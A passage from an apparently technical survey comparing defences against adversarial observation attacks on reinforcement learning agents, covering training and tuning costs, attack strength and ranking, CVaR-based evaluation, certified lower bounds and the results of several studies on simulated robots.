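ATLA's doubling follows from its design, but other differences in the table depend on when the researchers decided to stop training. WocaR-RL and SA-Reg learn from the same kind of unattacked data, though WocaR-RL appears to need less than half as many steps on three robots. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO on Hopper for 2 million steps, and Andam and colleagues trained all their agents for 2 million. Nakanishi and colleagues used versions with an LSTM where the published code included one, which may be why their SA-Reg agents trained for longer.

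Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL needs half as many training steps as RADIAL and the ATLA methods on three robots, and three quarters as many as each of the other defences on Ant. In Nakanishi and colleagues' list, it needs a fifth as many as ATLA on those three robots and half as many on Ant, where it needs no fewer than SA-Reg. Liang and colleagues took the other methods' settings from the original papers, and they explain that RADIAL needed more steps to converge. A fairer test would count the steps each method needs to reach the same return under the same attack.

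Training SAC with a separate adversary takes 6 times as many steps as training SAC alone on HalfCheetah, 11 times as many on Hopper, and a little over 4 times as many on Walker2d and Ant. VALT avoids these extra steps.

Fewer environment steps don't always mean fewer hours, though. SAC trains on a batch of 256 stored steps after every environment step, so it processes 256 million examples over 1 million steps. PPO processes only 20 million if it collects 2 million steps and trains on each ten times. VALT-EPS adds its gradient searches to SAC's updates, so VALT is most attractive for a slow simulator or a real robot, where each environment step takes a long time. On a simulator as fast as HalfCheetah, PPO with SA-Reg could well finish sooner despite needing more steps.

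### Searching for good settings

The hours given so far cover a single training run, but researchers usually try many settings before they find good ones. Andam and colleagues list the values they tried for each method. All the PPO-based methods have learning rates for the policy and value networks, and most of the searches also include an entropy bonus. Each defence adds settings of its own.

The table below shows the number of combinations, with every learning rate treated as a separate choice. The last column is the size of the full grid multiplied by the training time on HalfCheetah, with one run per combination.

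| Method | Settings added by the defence | Combinations of added settings | Runs in the full grid | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | Penalty weight | 4 | 72 | 158 |
| RADIAL | Penalty weight | 4 | 72 | 173 |
| WocaR-RL | Weight of the worst-case term, critic's learning rate, update speed of the critic's target copy | 18 | 324 | 807 |
| ATLA | Adversary's two learning rates, its entropy bonus, limit on its output | 16 | 288 | 729 |
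| PA-ATLA | Adversary's two learning rates, its entropy bonus | 8 | 144 | 658 |
| Advis | Penalty weight, treatment of long runs | 15 | 135 | 117 |

A single ATLA run takes only 1.16 times as long as an SA-Reg run, but a full search for ATLA would take 4.6 times as long as one for SA-Reg. WocaR-RL would need the longest search of all, even though it trains without an adversary.

These totals are rough. The list of learning rates for the adversary contains 0.0001 twice, which may be a misprint. If the list had three different values, ATLA would have 36 combinations of added settings instead of 16, and PA-ATLA 18 instead of 8. Repeating every run with three random seeds would triple all the hours. Advis's total of 117 hours assumes its faster time of 0.87 hours per run, and at 1.67 hours it would be 225. Both figures leave out the choice between its three loss terms, which depends on the robot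 and would triple the number of runs.

Researchers also have some choice over the size of a search grid, and could try fewer values for ATLA or more for SA-Reg. But each added setting multiplies the number of combinations, and a second learner adds several settings. Researchers must also attack every promising agent to find out which is the most robust.

Combining defences adds little training time. In their paper on constrained training, Andam and colleagues report 2.53 hours for RADIAL with SA-Reg, only 0.13 more than for RADIAL alone, which makes sense because both penalties can use the same bounds. WocaR-RL with SA-Reg took 2.76 hours, 0.27 more than WocaR-RL alone. This small increase is harder to explain, because SA-Reg needs bounds at every update and added 0.88 hours to PPO's optimisation. The combined version may have used a faster way to estimate the penalty. But two penalties have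 two weights to tune, so the search for good weights can still take much longer.

The same paper proposes RaC (robustness as a constraint), which avoids the search for the penalty weight λ by adjusting λ during training. In two of its three versions, the user sets a tolerance, such as a 20% loss of return under attack. The code raises λ when the estimated loss is above the tolerance and lowers λ when it is below.

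At each update, RaC must compare the sizes of the gradients for ordinary return and robustness, which takes extra time. The version based on SA-Reg took 2.50 hours, which was 19 minutes more than SA-Reg with a fixed weight. The version based on RADIAL took 3.01 hours, which was 29 minutes more than RADIAL combined with SA-Reg. Trying four fixed weights with SA-Reg takes 8.8 hours, so a single RaC run would clearly save time.

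But RaC replaces one setting with three: the tolerance, the speed at which λ changes and the highest value λ may reach. Andam and colleagues tried three tolerances, four speeds and four maximum values, which gives 48 combinations instead of 4. RaC saves time only if some of these settings work across many tasks without tuning. There is some evidence that the tolerance does, since 20% gave the most consistent results on the three robots.

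## How is robustness measured?

Researchers cannot compute the worst-case return exactly, so they attack the trained agent and report how much return it keeps, which is only an upper estimate of the worst case. A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is and can also put two defences in the wrong order. Suppose two agents have true worst-case returns of 1,000 and 2,000. If the attack exploits the second agent's weaknesses but not the first's, the measured returns might be 3,000 and 2,500.

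On HalfCheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues attacked an undefended PPO agent with a budget of 0.075, and its return fell only from 5,566 to 5,179. They concluded that the task is naturally robust up to that budget. With a budget of 0.15, the same attack reduced the return to 1,484, whereas the strongest of Zhang and colleagues' six attacks reduced a plain PPO agent's return to −660. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their agents separately, but a stronger attack might well have reduced the return substantially at 0.075 too.

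### Six attacks

This table lists the usual test attacks in their expected order of strength, weakest first.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What it needs from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | Nothing |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | Nothing | Policy gradients |
| Critic-based attack | Nothing | Policy gradients and the agent's own value network |
| Robust Sarsa | A value function for the agent | Policy gradients and practice runs |
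| SA-RL | An adversary network | Practice runs |
| PA-AD | A director network | Policy gradients and practice runs |

**MAD**, which Oikarinen and colleagues used on HalfCheetah, looks for the observation that changes the action distribution the most, so it tests SA-Reg agents on exactly what they trained for. It ignores whether the new action is worse, as does the ten-step gradient attack that Oikarinen and colleagues used on Atari games. As the gradient attack's budget rose from 0 to 3/255, their RADIAL agent's score in Freeway rose slightly, from 33.2 to 33.4. The increase is within the margin of error, but the researchers take such results as a sign that the attack is weak.

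They also tried an attack that trains a network to predict the robot's next state, uses it to simulate three steps, and picks the observation that moves the robot furthest from where it would otherwise have been. This did about as much damage as MAD. A robot can be far from that position without falling over, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest trying to make the robot fail instead.

The **critic-based attack** does aim at low reward, but it relies on the agent's own value network, which for PPO is the wrong kind. **Robust Sarsa**, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a suitable one:

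1. The attacker runs the agent without interference and records each state, action and reward.
2. It trains a network Q(s, a) to predict r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent took next. ("Sarsa" stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)
3. A penalty discourages large changes in Q when the action changes slightly. The agent rarely departs from its preferred actions, so without the penalty the network's predictions for other actions could be erratic.
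4. During the attack, a gradient search finds the false observation s̃ with the lowest Q(s, π(s̃)).

Robust Sarsa is still short-sighted, because its Q assumes that nobody attacks later.

**SA-RL** is the learned adversary from ATLA, trained against a finished agent, and **PA-AD** is the director and actor from PA-ATLA. Both can plan ahead but need a lot of training. Andam and colleagues trained each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker for 2 million steps, the same number as the agents.

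In their tests of six defences on three robots, the attacks did not rank in the expected order of strength. Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack in ten of the 18 combinations, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. For the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d, the lowest return was 3,736 under PA-AD and 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. This agent had trained against the same kind of adversary as PA-AD, which may have left it less prepared for other attacks. Robust Sarsa also has an easier learning problem, since it only has to predict the returns of a fixed agent.

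### Each attacker needs tuning

A learned attacker has learning rates and other settings of its own. With unsuitable settings, it may learn nothing useful and make the agent look robust. Andam and colleagues therefore tried every combination in a large grid:

| Attack | Settings varied | Combinations | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | Learning rate, penalty weight, update speed of the target copy | 144 | 432 |
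| SA-RL | Two learning rates, entropy bonus, limit on the output, initial randomness | 200 | 600 |
| PA-AD | Two learning rates, activation function, entropy bonus, clipping range | 432 | 1,296 |
| Total | | 776 | 2,328 |

Every agent faced 2,328 attackers on each robot, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in the earlier studies cited. Part of the increase comes from running each combination with three random seeds, all of which are counted in the last column.

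To test whether a few well-chosen attackers would be enough to measure robustness, researchers trained 432 PA-AD attackers against each of six defences and selected the strongest 5% (about 22) for each. They compared the settings in these groups using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of settings two groups share divided by the number that appear in either. Two groups of 22 that shared 4 settings would have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.10. Two random groups would share about one setting, giving a similarity of around 0.03.

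The similarities were low, so the best settings against one defence were mostly not the best against another. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because two attackers with the same settings but different seeds can also differ in strength. Repeating the search against a single defence would show how much is due to chance. Whatever the cause, a researcher who reuses the strongest attackers from an earlier paper may miss the ones that would defeat a new defence.

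### Averages can hide failures

Researchers have to decide how to summarise thousands of results per agent. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks. The agent that ranked first by both mean and median failed catastrophically against some attackers. The team considered another agent, which had no such failures, the most robust.

They recommend the minimum return and *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure best known from finance. CVaR_α is the average return over the strongest fraction α of attackers. If N attackers leave returns of J₁ ≤ J₂ ≤ … ≤ J_N, and k = αN is a whole number, then

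CVaR_α = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_k) / k

Suppose ten attackers leave two agents with these returns:

- Agent A: 100, 700, 3900, 4000, 4000, 4100, 4100, 4200, 4200, 4300
- Agent B: 2600, 2700, 2800, 2900, 3000, 3000, 3100, 3100, 3200, 3300

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4050 | 3000 |
| Mean (α = 1) | 3360 | 2970 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 2540 | 2800 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 400 | 2650 |
| Minimum (α = 0.1) | 100 | 2600 |

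Agent A has the higher mean and median, but two of the ten attackers defeat it. The right α depends on how much a rare failure matters. Andam and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.1, which correspond to the strongest 23 to 233 of their 2,328 attackers. Even within this range, the choice of α can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis was ahead of SA-Reg up to α = 0.02 and behind it at larger values.

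CVaR also depends on which attackers are in the grid, and a grid full of poor settings makes every agent look safer. If we added ten ineffective attackers that each left Agent A with 4,500, the strongest 20% would be four attackers instead of two, and A's CVaR would rise from 400 to 2,175. The minimum would stay at 100. CVaR values are therefore comparable only between agents that faced the same grid.

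Averaging over episodes can also hide failures before anyone calculates the CVaR. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. If an attack makes a robot fall at once in 200 episodes, for a return of 0, and the robot earns 4,000 in each of the other 800, the ordinary mean is 3,200 but the interquartile mean is 4,000. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide an attack that succeeds one time in five.

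### What a thorough test costs

Andam and colleagues used about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot to test the six defences, or 1,382 for each defence. Training an agent on HalfCheetah took between 0.87 and 4.57 hours, so testing took roughly 300 to 1,600 times as many hours as training, and about 630 times as many for SA-Reg. These ratios are approximate because CPU-hours add up the time on all processor cores, while the training times are elapsed hours.

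Training the attackers for one defence takes a long time because it uses about 4.2 billion environment steps in total, compared with 2 million for the agent. At plain PPO's speed, training the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers alone would take about 2,200 hours. The reported total is lower, so the attackers probably ran with faster settings than the agents.

The full test is too demanding to run on every agent from a search for good training settings. Andam and colleagues first discarded agents that did poorly without an attack. They tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers and ran the full test only on those that still performed well. Twenty random attackers have a 64% chance of including at least one of the strongest 5%, but only an 18% chance of including one of the strongest 1%. An agent with a weakness that few attackers exploit can therefore pass this screening, but the full test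 should expose the weakness.

The final agents were chosen by their results in the full test. If the published scores come from the same runs, they are probably a little too high, because picking the best of several candidates also favours those that scored well by chance.

Random search may reduce the computation needed to tune an attack. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random combinations of settings for the Robust Sarsa attack against PA-ATLA agents. None of the resulting attackers was stronger than the best from the full grid of 144 combinations, but the larger samples produced attackers that came close. They tested only this attack and this defence.

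### Greedy worst-case reward

Attacks can only show that an agent is vulnerable. To show that it's safe, we need a lower limit on its return. The inequality behind SA-Reg provides one, but Andam and colleagues' corrected version is usually too loose to be useful. For agents that choose from a short list of actions, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed calculating the damage from bounds on the network:

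1. For the current state, compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's score for each action, valid for every observation in B(s).
2. List the actions that an attacker might be able to provoke. An action is on the list if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
3. Take the listed action that the agent itself scores lowest, collect the reward, and repeat until the episode ends.

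The total is the *greedy worst-case reward* (GWC). It takes only one run to compute, but it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest return. In the delivery-robot example from the discussion of short-sighted attacks, if both streets are on the list, GWC sends the robot into Side Street for a return of 6 and misses the return of 2 on Main Street.

Finding a true lower limit on reward, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the *absolute worst-case reward*, requires trying every sequence of listed actions. This limit holds if neither the agent nor the game involves chance. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so two possible actions at each of 80 steps give about 10²⁴ sequences.

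The comparison of the two measures covered only the first 80 steps of Freeway and counted only whether the agent scored its first point. At three of the five budgets tested, the measures agreed in every episode. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC overestimated the agent's robustness in the other three. This agreement is good, but the test was easy because a single yes-or-no outcome over a short period gives an attacker little room for long-term planning.

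GWC can also be too pessimistic, because loose bounds add actions to its list that no attack could cause. In RoadRunner, the SA-Reg agent scored 44,300 under the ten-step attack, but its GWC was 0. The true worst case could be anywhere between the two. In Pong, an undefended agent kept a perfect score of 21 under the same attack, even at 3/255, while its GWC at 1/255 was −21. None of this agent's actions was certified, so GWC could pick a different action from the agent's own in every frame. The −21 may be due more to loose bounds than to any real weakness.

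Oikarinen and colleagues consider GWC more informative than the share of certified actions, since a certified action may still be a poor one. In Freeway, the SA-Reg agent had certificates for 100% of its actions and the RADIAL agent for 99.8%, but the RADIAL agent had the higher GWC score (33.25 versus 30.0).

### Certified lower bounds

Another way to get a guarantee is to add random noise to the agent's observations on purpose. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Without an attack, the agent sees a random point near the true state s. If an attacker shifts the observation by δ, the agent sees a random point near s + δ. When the shift is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap so much that the agent often sees something it could have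 seen anyway. For a total budget ε, the total variation distance between them is at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

In the Lunar Lander experiments, where the agent lands a spacecraft, σ is 0.05. A budget of 0.05 gives a distance of at most 0.38. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and the agent averages 80 without an attack. The attack can then lower the average by at most 0.38 × 100 = 38, which guarantees an average of at least 42. With a budget of 0.2, the distance can reach 0.95, which is too large to guarantee any average above the minimum of 0. More noise would reduce the distance but make the agent's task harder.

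Li and colleagues refine this argument by solving a convex optimisation problem to find the lowest score that any distribution of runs within the permitted distance could produce. They estimate the necessary averages from sampled runs and add a safety margin so that the bound holds with 99% confidence.

The score they certify isn't the plain average return but

(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ]

where a negative β penalises variable returns. An agent that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability has an average of 5, but with β = −0.6 it scores only 1.2. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the plain average. Agents trained with a moderately negative β generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for average return, even when the bound was on the average itself. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell again at −0.8, where the agent had become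 too cautious.

The guarantee covers much smaller attacks than the usual tests. Li and colleagues limit the total change over the whole episode to less than 1, measured either as the sum of all changes or as the square root of the sum of their squares. The standard HalfCheetah attack can shift each of 17 readings by 0.15 at each of 1,000 steps. By the second measure, that adds up to

0.15 × √17,000 ≈ 19.6

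A total budget of 1, spread evenly over the same readings and steps, would allow shifts of less than 0.008.

The derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that this change affects everything that follows. They also cite a proof by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) that, for agents with this kind of noise, one can assume the worst attacker uses its whole budget on the first step. The bound therefore covers attacks spread over an episode only where that proof applies.

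Li and colleagues tested their method on Lunar Lander, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine, but not on walking robots. They didn't attack the same agents, so the gap between their guarantees and the damage a real attacker could do is unknown.

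## Which defence keeps more return under attack?

SA-Reg has kept more return under attack than ATLA on every robot where researchers compared the two using PPO without memory or a second defence. However, PA-ATLA beat both on one robot, and most of the highest scores came from agents trained with both SA-Reg and another defence.

### Each new method beats the last

In 2020, SA-PPO's only competitors were plain PPO and early forms of adversarial training. Under the strongest attack of the time, plain PPO kept a return of 914 on Walker2d, while SA-PPO kept 2,076 or 2,468, depending on the solver. A year later, Zhang and colleagues attacked newly trained SA-PPO agents with SA-RL, their learned adversary. SA-RL reduced the return more than Robust Sarsa, until then the strongest attack, leaving 2,908 instead of 3,808 on Walker2d and 2,511 instead of 3,412 on Ant. The difference was smaller on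 Hopper and HalfCheetah. SA-PPO was still well ahead of plain PPO on all four robots.

The same study introduced ATLA. For each method, the team trained 21 agents, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. This table gives the lowest average return under any of six attacks, with the attack budget in brackets:

| Training method | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) |
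|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA-Reg | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 |

The last row is the version that Zhang and colleagues put forward as the best, and it came first on Ant too. For comparing the two families, the rows above it are more useful. Without memory, ATLA scored below SA-PPO on all three robots, and on Ant it scored 33 against 2,511. (Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but the scores in their own table are the other way round.)

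With an LSTM, ATLA overtook SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d but stayed behind on HalfCheetah and Ant. Its lead of 311 on Walker2d may be due to chance, because that is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. Each agent was tested for 50 episodes, and both agents' rewards had a standard deviation of more than 1,100 between episodes.

In this comparison, ATLA also has an LSTM, which gives it a memory that SA-PPO lacks. Zhang and colleagues didn't include an SA-PPO agent with an LSTM, so we can't tell whether one would have matched ATLA. On Ant, it might have come close to the combined method's 3,765. In later tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, PPO with SA-Reg and an LSTM, trained without an adversary, had a worst score of 3,196 on Ant, though those agents faced different attackers.

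According to Liang and colleagues, PA-ATLA was the most robust method on many of the simulated robots until they developed WocaR-RL. They retrained ATLA and PA-ATLA and attacked every agent with MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD at the usual budgets. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL kept 20% more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack. It also often had the highest final return on the other robots, and its lead was clearest under PA-AD.

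All of these winning methods used SA-Reg. Zhang and colleagues added it to ATLA, PA-ATLA normally included it, and WocaR-RL has a weighted version as one of its three parts. The results from 2020 to 2022 are therefore better evidence about what to add to SA-Reg than about whether adversarial training can replace it. Each team also ran the comparison that its own method won, and a team usually knows best how to tune its own method.

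### Each defence on its own

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues repeated the comparison without the additions. They trained every agent with PPO for 2 million steps, using the same small network without memory, and gave each agent only one defence. The table gives the lowest return under Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, after the large search for strong attackers described earlier.

| Defence | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) |
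|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

Of the older methods, four clearly belong to a single family: SA-Reg and RADIAL use regularisation, and ATLA and PA-ATLA use adversarial training. On HalfCheetah, both regularisation methods kept about twice as much return under attack as PA-ATLA and more than ten times as much as ATLA. On Hopper, SA-Reg kept the most, while RADIAL and ATLA were level. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA kept three times as much as RADIAL, the better of the two regularisation methods.

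Advis kept the most return under attack on all three robots, beating the next-best defence by 39% on Hopper, 33% on Walker2d and only 2% on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, it also had the highest average return against the strongest attackers (CVaR) at every fraction of attackers tested.

Andam and colleagues give no scores for an undefended PPO agent, so we can't say whether the weakest defences in the table, such as WocaR-RL on its own, protected the agent at all.

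### The winner depends on the attack

On Walker2d, the defence that came first was not the same under every attack:

| Defence | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| RADIAL | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| ATLA | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| WocaR-RL | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

PA-ATLA had the highest return under both attacks that train an adversary by reinforcement learning, and its return under SA-RL was more than twice that of Advis. PA-ATLA scored below Advis only under Robust Sarsa. Without that attack, PA-ATLA would have had the highest worst-case score on Walker2d, at 3,737.

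On Hopper, ATLA kept a return of 1,452 under the SA-RL attack, the second-highest of the six, but only 869 under Robust Sarsa. Like PA-ATLA, it may have been less robust to attacks unlike those in its training.

Adversarial training doesn't always protect an agent, even against the type of adversary it trained with. On HalfCheetah, ATLA kept a return of 974 under the Robust Sarsa attack but only 343 under SA-RL, which uses the same kind of adversary as ATLA. The test is much harder than the training because the training adversary must keep adjusting to a changing agent, while a test attacker spends all of its 2 million steps on one fixed agent. The researchers also keep the best of hundreds of such attackers.

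The standard deviations on Walker2d are very large. SA-Reg's score of 401, for example, has a standard deviation of 2,097. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. SA-Reg's 401 therefore describes a typical episode under attack, and the average return could be several times as high. If the robot fell early in 80% of episodes and earned 400, but kept walking in the other 20% and earned 5,500, the interquartile mean would be 400, the ordinary mean 1,420 and the standard deviation 2,040.

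### Old and new scores for the same defences

Two of the defences in the rerun also appeared in the 2021 study in the same basic form, without memory or a second defence:

| Robot | SA-Reg, 2021 | SA-Reg, 2026 | ATLA, 2021 | ATLA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 1,129 | 976 | 869 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 401 | 2,213 | 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 3,796 | 2,170 | 343 |

SA-Reg outperformed ATLA under attack on all three robots in both studies, although its lead on Walker2d in the 2026 study is small compared with the spread between episodes. In Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments with SAC, SA-Reg had a higher worst score than a separately trained adversary on three of four robots, all except Hopper.

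The scores themselves are much less consistent. On Hopper, they hardly changed between the two studies. On Walker2d, both defences scored 86% to 90% lower in 2026, below the undefended PPO agent's 2021 score. On HalfCheetah, ATLA scored 84% lower in 2026, while SA-Reg scored higher.

Stronger testing probably explains part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues attacked each agent with hundreds of adversaries, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328 and added PA-AD. Switching from the mean to the interquartile mean, which leaves out the occasional episode an agent survives, may also have lowered some scores. ATLA's 2021 score on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 2,097, almost as large as the score itself, so that agent was probably already failing in many episodes.

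The training differed too. The ATLA agents on Hopper trained for 5 million steps in 2021, but for 2 million in the rerun, which gave every agent the same number of steps. Learning under attack takes longer, so this limit may have stopped ATLA too early. The rerun also used a newer version of the simulator.

### What the rerun can't settle

Running each defence alone makes it easier to see what it contributes, but removes parts that some methods need. This harms WocaR-RL most. Liang and colleagues explain that an adversary can provoke many different actions from a sensitive network, which makes the worst-case value low. They included the SA-Reg term to keep this range of actions small. Without it, the critic may give low values to nearly everything and offer the agent little guidance.

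The two studies report different results for WocaR-RL without SA-Reg. On Hopper, it beat ATLA and PA-ATLA in Liang and colleagues' ablation, but in the rerun it scored 596, slightly below PA-ATLA's 615 and well below ATLA's 869. One possible reason is that the original code fixed the attack budget at 0.01 during training, while the rerun gradually raised it to the full 0.075, which gives the adversary a much wider range of actions to choose from.

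The rerun tested ATLA without SA-Reg or an LSTM. In the 2021 results, adding an LSTM raised ATLA's worst score by 248 on Hopper, 1,006 on Walker2d and 315 on HalfCheetah, so the rerun used a weaker version than the one its inventors recommended. We don't know how much an LSTM would have helped SA-Reg or RADIAL under the same attackers.

Andam and colleagues also rewrote all the methods, and some of their versions differ from the originals. In their ATLA, the attack budget the agent faces rises gradually during training, while the adversary always trains with the full budget. The original had no such schedule. They consider it important for the agent's convergence, so it should help ATLA.

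Their PA-ATLA uses a different formula to turn the director's target action into a false observation. The formula in the main text minimises the distance between the agent's action and the target. The one in the appendix omits the target and only maximises the change in the agent's action, which is probably a misprint. If the code worked that way, the director would have no influence, and the agent would have trained against a short-sighted attack much like MAD.

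Choosing the final agents by their full test results could also have affected the ranking, because it favours methods with many candidates. ATLA had 288 combinations of settings and SA-Reg had 72, so this bias should have helped ATLA more, which makes its low scores more notable.

Variation between training runs is a harder problem. Each method was trained with three random seeds, but the published standard deviations measure variation between episodes. An average over 1,000 episodes has little random error, so even the gap of 83 between Advis and RADIAL on HalfCheetah is probably real for those particular agents, though another round of training might reverse it.

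Andam and colleagues have an interest in the result because Advis is their own method. They also trained it with higher learning rates to suit its larger batches. Their interest matters less for the comparison between SA-Reg and ATLA, since they invented neither, although most of their work is on regularisation.

They checked Advis on another training algorithm, *asynchronous advantage actor-critic* (A3C), in which several copies of the agent collect data in parallel. This test used only Robust Sarsa and left out adversarial training:

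| Defence with A3C | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,638 | 992 | 714 |
| RADIAL | 4,045 | 955 | 1,726 |
| Advis | 4,164 | 996 | 2,170 |

Advis came first again, but by only 4 points on Hopper, where the standard deviations are above 100. RADIAL was far ahead of SA-Reg on Walker2d, but with PPO it had scored lower than SA-Reg under the same attack. The better of the two penalties therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the robot. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the worst scores with an attack budget of 0.15 were 78 for Advis, 74 for SA-Reg and 56 for RADIAL.

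### Adding SA-Reg to another defence

In their companion paper on constrained training, Andam and colleagues tested RADIAL and WocaR-RL with SA-Reg added. Their scores for SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL alone are identical to those in the rerun, down to the standard deviations. The second paper therefore reuses the same results for these three and doesn't confirm them independently. The combinations are new:

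| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg alone | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

Adding SA-Reg improved both defences on every robot under every attack. It raised WocaR-RL from almost no return to some of the best scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

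Adding a second defence to SA-Reg raises the return under attack on HalfCheetah, by 818 with RADIAL and 601 with WocaR-RL. On Hopper, WocaR-RL adds 22 and RADIAL subtracts 75, so someone who already uses SA-Reg would gain little or nothing from either. The gains are largest on Walker2d, at 3,576 and 4,043. None of the three defences scored above 550 there alone, but both pairs that include SA-Reg kept about 4,000 or more.

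The search for good settings may partly explain this large effect on Walker2d. The search for SA-Reg alone covered penalty weights up to 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues tried weights up to 1 in 2020. Different code may scale the penalty differently, so these numbers might not be directly comparable. If a heavier penalty had made SA-Reg robust on Walker2d by itself, the second defence would look less valuable. Using two defences also means tuning two weights, which produces more agents to choose from. The older SA-PPO score of 2,908 on this robot is another reason to suspect that SA-Reg can score higher than 401.

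Both combinations beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and Advis beat both on Hopper. Its first place on all three robots in the rerun was therefore a win against single defences only. Neither paper has results for Advis with SA-Reg. (The RaC methods, which adjust the penalty weight during training, did better than the combinations on all three robots, with best scores of 4,802, 1,487 and 4,644.)

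The companion paper also has no results for ATLA or PA-ATLA with SA-Reg, so the 2021 study remains the main evidence for combining the two families. In that study, adding SA-Reg to ATLA with an LSTM raised its worst score by 548 on Hopper, 2,321 on HalfCheetah and 3,049 on Ant, but by only 20 on Walker2d. The resulting scores are in the same range as those of the 2026 combinations, though higher on Hopper and lower on Walker2d. But the 2021 agents had memory and faced fewer attackers, so we can't tell which type of combination is better. Settling that would require training ATLA with SA-Reg and RADIAL with SA-Reg on the same networks and testing both with the same attackers.

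### Do the bounds explain why combinations work?

Andam and colleagues explain these improvements with upper limits on how much return an attack can take away. The limit for RADIAL, given earlier, contains both SA-Reg's distance D̄ and RADIAL's own loss, so reducing both should help.

For WocaR-RL, they derived a new inequality of the same form. Let V_wc(s) be the expected return from state s when the strongest adversary attacks at every step, and let A_wc(s, a) = Q_wc(s, a) − V_wc(s). This *worst-case advantage* is what the agent gains by taking action a now instead of being attacked now, if attacks follow at every later step. The inequality is

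J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)] / (1−γ) + [ 4·R_max / (1−γ)² ] · D̄

where the average E covers the states and actions of the unattacked agent. The first term resembles WocaR-RL's loss, which favours actions with high worst-case values, and the second is SA-Reg's penalty. Andam and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason for combining the two.

However, the inequality contains no new information about WocaR-RL. By an identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, and that Andam and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs, E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ) is exactly equal to the loss J(π) − J(π^wc). Call this loss G, and call SA-Reg's original limit on it B. The new inequality then reads

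G ≤ −G + 2B

Adding G to both sides and dividing by 2 gives G ≤ B, which is the inequality for SA-Reg alone. In the earlier example of an agent that must stay on a road, G was 18.2 and B was 20. The new limit would be −18.2 + 40 = 21.8, which is correct but looser than the old limit of 20. Taken literally, minimising the first term, −G, would mean maximising the loss G. WocaR-RL avoids this by holding the critic fixed while it updates the policy.

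A different inequality in the same paper gives a better reason. It compares the worst-case returns of the policy before an update, π_k, and the policy after it, π:

J(π^wc) − J(π_k^wc) ≥ E[A_wc(s, a)] / (1−γ) − c·D(π, π^wc) − γ·c·D(π, π_k)

Here A_wc belongs to the old policy, the states come from the old policy's data, and the new policy chooses the actions. D is the total variation distance averaged over those states, and c is 2/(1−γ)² times the largest absolute value of A_wc. Each of the three terms corresponds to a part of the training:

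- WocaR-RL's loss raises the first term by making actions with high worst-case values more likely.
- SA-Reg reduces the second term by making the agent act more similarly with and without an attack.
- PPO's clipping limits the third term by keeping the new policy close to the old one.

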